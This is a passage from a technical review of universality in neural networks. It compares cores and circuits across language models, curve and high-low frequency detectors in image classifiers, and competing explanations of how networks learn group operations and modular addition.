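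The mechanism recurs in all three networks if the standard is "represents addition by rotation", but not if the frequencies must also match. Networks that meet the looser standard may still compute the sum differently, since two algorithms known from this task, the clock and the pizza, both place numbers on circles.

The result can also change with the length of training. When Schiffman continued training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and used nearly all 26 frequencies. Networks that use nearly every frequency must share most of them, so networks trained the same way could fail the stricter standard soon after they learn to add and pass it later. When Schiffman switched the penalty off after the networks had learned the task, they continued to use only a few frequencies.

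### Cores in six language models

Schiffman applied the method to six language models from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, plus Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. On subject–verb agreement, each model had a one-dimensional core in its late layers. Schiffman measured performance as the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always reverses the preference scores 0.

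With only the core left, the models scored at least 0.91. Reversing the core reduced the score to less than 0.10, and removing it reduced the score to between 0.10 and 0.24. The scores after removal are well below chance, so something outside the core must push the models towards the wrong verb. A likely candidate is the second noun in the test sentences, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", which always differed in number from the subject.

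Positions along the core correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a core that controls agreement has to separate singular from plural. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman corrected for whether each noun was singular or plural, so some of the differences between sentences of the same type were also shared across models.

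Indirect object identification required two cores, one where the repeated name occurs and one at the final token. Together they had between 16 and 143 dimensions. On new sentences, the models scored above 0.99 with only these cores left, and reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name. Removing both cores lowered their scores to between 0.53 and 0.69, so in some models the cores did not contain everything the task depends on.

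Schiffman then fitted a matrix to predict the final core from the earlier one, and tested whether it also worked in other models. This resembles stitching, but transfers a step of the computation instead of a set of activations. Linear maps fitted to ordinary activations translated between the models' cores. For the test, Schiffman replaced the earlier core's state with its state from the sentence that repeats the other name. A model's own matrix explained an average of 77 per cent of the resulting change in the final core. A matrix from another model explained 60 per cent, but about 0 per cent when the translation was fitted to shuffled data.

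This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between activations, because it predicts the effect of an intervention that was not used in the fitting. But the test treats everything between the two cores as one linear step, so two models could pass it while using different attention heads, or different numbers of heads, to carry out that step.

### What a linear match shows

If a linear map turns one network's activations into another's, the two networks represent the same information at that point. The match does not show how the earlier layers computed the information or whether the later layers use it. A failed match does not prove that the mechanisms differ, because one network may encode the same variable along a curve. Linear matches both before and after a non-linear step are more informative. In the theorem by Yamins and Nayebi, such matches guarantee that some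 neurons correspond one to one.

Studies of indirect object identification show how much the judgment depends on the test. Tigges and colleagues found that the three-step plan from GPT-2 small largely held in Pythia models. Using Congruity, Sun and Toneva found little equivalence between the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Schiffman found that a linear relation between two stages of the task carries over from GPT-2 to three other families, but did not test Pythia. These results are compatible because models can follow the same plan while representing its steps differently.

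## Curve detectors and other early features in image classifiers

The first detailed evidence that features recur across networks came from image classifiers. Most of it comes from the early layers of convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Researchers gathered it mainly between 2015 and 2021, often judging by eye whether two neurons matched.

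### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curved lines and boundaries in a particular orientation. The best-studied examples are ten neurons in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses to images, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, developed these four in detail.

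They began with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained curves, even when the team also optimised for variety. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the activation, so the method shows what causes the neuron to fire, but only in the most extreme case.

To test one of the neurons on ordinary photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without looking at its activations. The crops that activated it strongly were reliably curves in the expected orientation. But the neuron was active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases did not look like curves. When the team weighted the cases by activation strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy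 images, and found that many crops labelled as unrelated contained faint curves. A sceptic could still argue that the neuron may have a second function.

Computer-drawn curves ruled out the possibility that this neuron was a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. Plain arcs raised its activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, while angles had a weaker effect. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew, and together the ten neurons covered most orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill the two large gaps that remained.

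The remaining arguments concern the weights. The neurons in mixed3b receive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. When an earlier and a later detector have similar orientations, the positive weights between them are arranged along a curve, so the later neuron responds to a matching piece of curve at each point. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the team used this account to set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. These responded much like the natural ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, although they handled colour and texture less well. The algorithm read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves. The natural neurons may do more, since they also have many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

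### Counterparts in other architectures

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three convolutional networks that differ from InceptionV1 in depth and wiring. They saw some of the same early features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had matched neurons with similar visualisations without comparing the circuits behind them. They thought a rigorous comparison would match features over several layers of each network and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. They planned to compare models in a third article on curve detectors, but it does not appear in the series.

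Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* reports this "combing" in many models, including some trained on Places365, which makes the resemblance between their detectors more convincing. Nobody had designed or predicted combing, so it is harder to dismiss as something researchers saw because they were looking for it. Its cause is unclear. It may recur because the networks were trained on similar photographs, in which curves often have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock. It may also be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector, in which case it recurs because the networks are built and trained in similar ways.

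*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. These neurons help later ones detect the boundaries of objects.

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could take neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any orientation and place their inputs on opposite sides, or it could combine neurons that already respond to a contrast in one direction. The weights of InceptionV1 supported the first. Each detector's strongest inputs fell into two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and all the detectors used the same two groups.

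The team found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. They then compared the circuits in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, using a factorisation that summarises a detector's incoming weights as two weighted groups of neurons. In all three, one group represented fine texture and the other coarse texture. The factorisation would have returned two groups for any weights, but those groups could have represented something else.

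InceptionV1's connections into the layer with the detectors pass through a narrow bottleneck, which could have made the weights look more neatly divided. In this comparison, the same two groups also appeared in networks without the bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

### What the comparison held constant

These networks had different architectures, but all were convolutional, all learned by small adjustments to their weights, and most were trained on the same photographs, from ImageNet. If ImageNet has unusually many blurred backgrounds, for example, every network trained on it could learn high-low frequency detectors, whatever its architecture. The work with Places365 used different photographs but gave less evidence. In an AlexNet trained on those images, the team found only candidate detectors, for three directions. Both datasets consist of photographs, so even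 a perfect match would not show what networks learn from other kinds of images.

Matching by eye could also have biased the results, because the researchers knew which InceptionV1 neuron they wanted to match and could choose the best candidate in another network. They did not report how many searches failed, or how similar the best candidate for an unrelated neuron would have looked. A better design would have had people rate pairs of visualisations without knowing which were supposed to match.

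### Counting matches between separately trained networks

An earlier study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), avoided the second problem by automatically comparing every neuron in a layer. The team trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of test images correctly. For each neuron in the first network, they found the neuron in the same layer of the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They also tried to predict each neuron's activations in one network from a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the same layer of the other.

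| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.48 |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, even in the third layer, and others had none. Matches became rarer from the first layer to the fourth, even though each neuron in the fourth has four times as many possible partners. A measure that can also detect non-linear relationships gave similar results.

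A neuron without a counterpart in another network may still represent something that both networks represent. For example, two networks could represent the same range of faces, one with five neurons and the other with six, leaving at least one neuron without a counterpart. To test this, Li and colleagues added a penalty that forced each prediction to use few neurons. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each neuron in the other network, with an error of 0.24. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons was enough, and the error hardly rose. Small groups of neurons in the two networks therefore carried similar information, even where individual neurons did not match.

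They learned little about the deeper layers from the same method. In the fifth layer, the error was lower with a moderate penalty (0.44) than without one (0.48). This should not happen if the fitting works properly, because removing the penalty can't make the best possible fit worse. The high errors in the deeper layers may therefore reflect poor fitting as well as real differences between the networks.

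A high correlation between two neurons also doesn't show that they detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated because dogs have fur. They avoided this problem by studying individual neurons carefully enough to know what each detected, but they did not count matches systematically. Li and colleagues did count them, but had established the function of few, if any, of the neurons.

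### Features that do not fit single neurons

Both approaches compare networks neuron by neuron, but the neuron is often the wrong unit of comparison. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer the network spreads that feature across several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. If another network mixed the same features differently, its neurons would not match those of InceptionV1, even though both networks represent cars.

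A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

where *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is the strength of that feature. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to five early layers of the network. The dictionary contained features that closely matched the known curve detectors and others that filled several of the gaps between their orientations. One of the neurons that respond to two different curves split into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened.

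The original list of ten neurons therefore didn't fully describe how InceptionV1 represents curves. A researcher who compared only neurons might find a curve detector in one network but not in another, and wrongly conclude that the second doesn't represent that orientation. But the number of features found also depends on the penalty, which the analyst chooses. Gorton presents the results as early examples from one network, so they don't show whether the extra curve detectors recur in others.

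*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a method that learns a single dictionary of concepts for several vision models with different architectures, so that each entry refers to the same concept in every model. Researchers could use it to check whether a curve feature is active in all the models or only some, without first deciding which neurons correspond. Earlier work usually trained a separate dictionary for each network and then looked for matching entries, which requires a lot of work when there are many networks.

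A shared entry would still be weaker evidence than a shared circuit. It shows that the models respond to the same images, but they could do so if one detected fur and another detected dogs, since the two are correlated. The autoencoder is also trained to find entries that work in several models at once. Researchers would need to compare the results with those from networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other methods, and then test what each model uses the feature for.

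Vision transformers would be a demanding test of whether these detectors recur across architectures. They cut an image into patches and use attention to move information between them, whereas a convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the whole image. All the detectors described so far come from convolutional networks, so their recurrence does not show that a transformer would learn them too.

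### Natural images as the common cause

The leading explanation for shared early features is that photographs have a common statistical structure. The first layer of an image classifier typically learns filters for short edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field showed that similar filters appear without any classification task. They learned a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural images using only a few entries per patch, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. The entries resembled the edge detectors in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual information.

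Animals are a useful comparison because they share neither the architecture nor the training method of an image classifier. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* notes that the first-layer neurons of trained classifiers are often selective for orientation and stripe width, as neurons in V1 are. It also reports that a classifier responds to shapes in a way that resembles V4, a later visual area. One reviewer of the study was less impressed by the general resemblance, because neurons in V2 and V4 were already known to respond to curved borders, and any useful representation of objects in natural scenes would have to include borders. On this view, we should expect to find curve detectors in both brains and classifiers.

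If experience with images is the cause, different images should lead to different detectors. Henderson and Serences (2021) cite evidence for this in animals. Raising kittens or young mice among contours of a single orientation can change the range of orientations their visual cortex responds to. An adult animal's visual cortex therefore depends partly on what the animal has seen, as a trained network depends partly on its training images.

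High-low frequency detectors are a more interesting case because few people would have predicted them. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in artificial networks first and in animals later would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that these detectors might be a candidate. In 2026, the University of Göttingen announced that some neurons in mouse V1 have a similar receptive field (the region of the image to which a neuron responds), with one part that prefers fine texture and another that prefers a coarse pattern. The researchers used a model fitted to recordings from the mice to design images that should activate these neurons, and confirmed the predictions in living animals.

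The resemblance is close but incomplete. In the mouse neurons, the fine texture can shift position while the coarse pattern stays fixed, whereas InceptionV1 builds both sides from general texture detectors. The purpose appears similar, since one of the neuroscientists says these signals help separate an object from its background. The result makes it less likely that high-low frequency detectors are peculiar to convolutional networks or to ImageNet, but it does not show that mice and classifiers compute them the same way.

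### Why later layers may differ

The statistics of natural images explain edge detectors better than dog-head detectors, because almost every photograph contains edges and a network trained for almost any visual task can use them. Later features depend more on the categories the network has to tell apart. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. A network that only sorts photographs into kitchens, beaches and streets would gain little from detecting dog breeds. The early entries in a "periodic table" of visual features might therefore be much the same for all networks, while later entries would depend on the task.

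The matches counted by Li and colleagues partly fit this pattern. They became rarer from the first layer to the fourth, but more common again in the fifth. All the networks had the same task, so different categories can't explain the decline. It may instead have occurred because complex information can be divided among neurons in more ways than simple information. The neuron counts alone are not enough to tell whether the networks represent different information or divide the same information differently.

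Comparing separately trained networks could also help explain later circuits, such as the dog-head detectors in InceptionV1. Over several layers, the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They did not report whether separately trained networks use the same two pathways. If all of them did, this would suggest that something in the task or the training favours two pathways. If some detected the jumble instead, researchers would have to examine a new network to know whether it has two pathways.

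### How much recurrence added

The evidence that decided between rival explanations of curve detectors came from InceptionV1 alone, not from recurrence across networks. Drawn curves ruled out the clock-detector explanation, and the weights showed how the neurons work. Suppose that this evidence favours "detects curves" over the best alternative by 100 to 1. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the neurons detect curves is 0.990. If we count curve detectors as present in all three reference networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), Laplace's rule gives prior odds of 4 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.998. If none of the three had curve detectors, it would be 0.96.

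These figures are illustrative and assume the three networks are typical and correctly identified. The shared training images do little to weaken the evidence here, because InceptionV1 was trained on them too. But the three networks would be much weaker evidence about the features of a network trained on medical scans or satellite pictures.

Recurrence added more to the explanation of high-low frequency detectors, because the two components also appeared in networks without the bottleneck. Training ten more copies of InceptionV1 from other seeds could not have shown this, since every copy would have had the same bottleneck.

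Researchers can also use the comparison to decide where to start with a new convolutional classifier. They can look for high-low frequency detectors about a third of the way through the network, and for two groups of texture detectors among those detectors' inputs. They still have to examine the new network to learn which orientations its neurons cover, since these vary slightly between networks.

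## Algorithms learned by networks trained on group operations

Networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo 59 are easier to study than image classifiers, because nobody knows in advance which features an image classifier ought to contain. Researchers understand the mathematics of these simpler tasks completely, can list every possible input and can train hundreds of small networks. In the best-known study of such tasks, one explanation appeared to fit every network, whatever its seed, architecture or group, but other researchers later examined the same kinds of network and disputed that explanation.

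### Addition as rotation

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into another element of the set. Moving the brackets in a chain of combinations must not change the result, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, in which 3 + 4 = 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 2. This group is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every element. Another group, S5, contains the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the order can change the result.

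A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo 5, we can represent each number by a rotation of 72 degrees per unit. The rotations for 3 and 4 are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144 degrees, the rotation for 2. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones that work independently, and every finite group has a limited number of these. Addition modulo 5 has one that rotates by 72 degrees per unit, one that rotates by 144, and a trivial one that leaves everything in place.

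A network trained on this task gives each possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest. If it represents numbers as rotations by an angle ω per unit, the logit can be

2cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix that rotates forward by *a* + *b* and back by *c*. The cosine is largest when the two rotations cancel, which happens at the right answer. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the logits are:

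| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 degrees per unit | −1.62 | 0.62 | **2** | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| 144 degrees per unit | 0.62 | −1.62 | **2** | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | **4** | −1 | −1 |

Either rotation is enough to find the right answer, but using both raises the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 1.38 to 5. A network can therefore benefit from learning several representations, and different networks may learn different ones.

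### One algorithm in every network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use the same algorithm for any finite group, called group composition via representations. It has three steps. Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix that represents *a*, and *ab* is the result of combining *a* and *b*.

1. The embedding weights turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
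2. The hidden neurons multiply these matrices, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate *c*, the output weights multiply ρ(*ab*) by the matrix of *c*'s inverse and take the trace. The trace is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which it is when *c* = *ab*.

They first examined one network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on S5. Apart from the trivial one, S5 has six irreducible representations, with matrices of sizes 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network used two of them, the sign representation and the standard representation. The sign representation is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

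The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. The rest appeared to be noise, since removing it reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. The embedding weights used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons worked with the sign representation, 119 with the standard one, and two were always off. Ablating the directions that hold the product ρ(*ab*) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

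The evidence for the second step was weaker. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product of ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately accounted for 77 per cent. The team recovered the product matrices from the activations by a linear change of coordinates, and ablating everything else did not hurt performance. But they explained how the neurons multiply the matrices only in the one-dimensional case, where the matrices are single numbers.

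Chughtai and colleagues then looked for their algorithm in networks trained on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon), the symmetric groups S5 and S6 (all permutations of five and six objects), and the alternating group A5 (the even permutations of five objects). For each group, they trained a transformer and a simpler network without attention, using four random seeds for each architecture, which made 56 networks in total. For every combination of group and architecture, the representations the networks had learned explained on average at least 93 per cent of the variance in the input and output weights. They concluded that all the networks ran the algorithm.

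The networks differed in which representations they used. Of 50 further networks trained on S5, most learned two representations, typically the sign and standard ones. Some learned more, but none learned the largest. Networks also learned representations in different orders during training, and transformers learned fewer than the simpler networks did. These findings led to the conclusion, reported earlier, that the evidence favours weak universality.

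*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron squares its input, trained on every pair of group elements. It proves that, in an idealised version of training, each neuron almost surely ends up using a single irreducible representation, determined by its random starting weights. If the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter, as in modular addition, each non-trivial representation is equally likely. This would explain why separately trained networks learn the same kind of neuron but use different frequencies, as Schiffman's three transformers did. The proof does not cover networks with ReLU neurons, such as those of Chughtai and colleagues.

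### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiments on S5 and S6 with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks work with subgroups and never multiply matrices, except in the trivial sense of multiplying the signs. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave the fifth object in its place form a subgroup. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The 24 rearrangements that move the fifth object to second place form a coset of this subgroup.

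A single neuron can help check whether two rearrangements, carried out in turn, move an object from place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first moves the object from place 1 to place *i*, and the second moves whatever is in place *j* to place 5. Together they move the object from 1 to 5 exactly when *i* = *j*. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron's input from the first rearrangement is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on *i*, and its input from the second is the negative of the corresponding value for *j*. The inputs cancel only if *i* = *j*, so a non-zero sum rules out every answer that moves the object from 1 to 5. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those cases. There are 25 possible pairs of starting and ending places, and knowing which pairs apply identifies the rearrangement.

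Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. More than 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the S5 networks and at least 98 per cent in the other two. They also tested whether the neurons rely on cancellation. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value, which is positive for any non-zero sum, reduced the loss. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

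Their account also predicts much of the evidence for matrix multiplication. If a candidate answer gets one point for every object that it sends to the same place as the true answer does, the true answer gets 5 points and no other candidate gets more than 3. A candidate's score is always one more than the trace that the matrix algorithm calculates with the standard representation, so the two algorithms rank the answers the same way.

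Recovering the product matrices from the neurons doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices either. Every entry of the standard representation's matrix for *ab* is a weighted sum of the 25 yes-or-no facts about where *ab* moves the objects. If the neurons together record those facts, a linear map can produce the matrix from them.

This disagreement was partly about what the networks contain. Stander and colleagues looked for a table of representation matrices in the weights and for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, and found evidence of neither beyond the sign representation. For some subgroups, they found circuits that used different representations in different runs. These count as different circuits under the matrix account, although they behave identically, but as the same circuit under the coset account. Researchers who held different accounts would therefore also disagree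 about whether a circuit had recurred.

### Accuracy guarantees for individual networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts each described part of the same structure. In all 100 networks they trained on S5, the neurons used single representations, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported.

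Their explanation starts with what they call a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the rearrangements of four objects, one ρ-set is the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of S5, one is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron whose input depends on where a matrix sends one of these vectors has both properties found earlier. It uses a single representation, and it responds the same way to all rearrangements that send the vector to the same place. Those rearrangements form a coset.

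A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, and the neurons must all measure positions along the same direction. Neither earlier account described how the neurons fit together in this way. The new account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues couldn't. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and their networks learned the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors and the other's has ten, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the smaller this set was, the more often the 50 networks had learned the representation.

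To test the explanations, they used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which had tried it on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The method turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. The program constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
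2. It calculates how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network still gives the right answer. A false explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the program measures how far the real network departs from the ideal one. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so a good explanation should also make the calculation faster. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a tension between accuracy and simplicity, since a shorter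 proof usually gives a looser guarantee.

The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and using it took about a third as long as checking every input. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, because about half the networks had a guarantee near 100 per cent and most of the others had none. All the networks were in fact almost perfectly accurate. The program that Wu and colleagues built from the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

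They then inspected the networks without a good guarantee. In 45 of the 100, the structure did not match the explanation. Some measured positions along different directions for different pairs of vectors, and others lacked neurons for some pairs. The first kind had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. The other 55 networks matched the explanation and had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

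The calculation assumes the worst about anything an explanation leaves open, so a weak guarantee is not strong evidence that the explanation is false. The coset explanation leaves a lot open, including the network's bias terms and how the output weights differ within a coset. Interventions, by contrast, can appear to support a false explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions was therefore weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could still count strongly against it.

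Much of the dispute over matrices and cosets was therefore about the level of description, because every network contained both patterns. Both accounts treated the pattern in individual neurons as if it determined the algorithm. But the 45 networks that don't fit the fuller explanation have a different structure from the rest, which neither earlier description revealed.

### The clock and the pizza

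A separate dispute concerned modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and argued that the networks learn at least two algorithms. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, as in the rotation example. This involves multiplying their coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention weights that depend on the input.

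The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. All pairs with the same sum, modulo 12, have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find that line. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons easily compute. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum.

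The weakness is visible in the logits that the two algorithms produce:

- clock: cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(ω(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

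Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with fixed attention to one that learned its attention. When they isolated individual circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. This network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, while the network with learned attention was still 100 per cent accurate with three.

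They also defined a measure called distance irrelevance. To compute it, they took the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among inputs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged this over all differences, and divided the result by the logit's standard deviation across all inputs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends mainly on the difference, as in the pizza algorithm. The first network scored 0.17 and the second 0.85. When they gradually increased the strength of attention in other networks, the algorithm changed abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

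At this stage, the disagreement with earlier work was about the networks, which had apparently learned different computations for the same task depending on their architecture. A researcher whose reference networks all had fixed attention would have found the pizza algorithm repeatedly, and could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a target network with learned attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the single-layer transformers had embeddings close enough to circles for the comparison, and the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found no circle in the embeddings of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters that had learned the task, although the network's outputs were periodic.

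The clock and pizza algorithms are also easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that patterns designed for the clock explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial pizza logits, and that patterns designed for the pizza explain the same share in artificial clock logits. A high figure for one algorithm therefore does not rule out the other. In the study's networks, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule, which is strongly clock-like.

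The pizza account was incomplete in the same way as the matrix account. Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the hidden layer produces by listing its outputs for all inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this method treats the layer as a black box and doesn't explain how the layer computes the answer from the average.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 form one coset, those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 form another, and only 10 is in both.

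This does not work directly for a prime number such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. In the rotation example modulo 5, the numbers appear in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first circle and 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 on the second. A neuron centred on 3 would respond to 2, 3 and 4 on the first circle and to 0, 3 and 1 on the second, so only 3 is in both sets.

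They tested this account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*. In most settings, the network remained accurate when they replaced the neurons with such waves. They also proved that a set of random frequencies is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others if its size is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies learned grew at about this rate in the clock and pizza architectures and in the simpler networks. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that matched those cosets.

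The disagreement here is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may be very different, and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The abstract algorithm recurs more widely because it leaves out the differences between the circuits. It may be enough to explain how networks generally add, but predicting which inputs are most likely to cause errors requires the lower-level description, because only the pizza circuit has trouble with opposite numbers.

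Even on this account, the number of frequencies a network uses varies with its architecture, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for addition modulo 59, while networks with an extra layer or a learned embedding use only a handful. Based on results for cyclic groups and permutations, McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for all groups. They did not test the groups in between, or larger models such as language models that track permutations.

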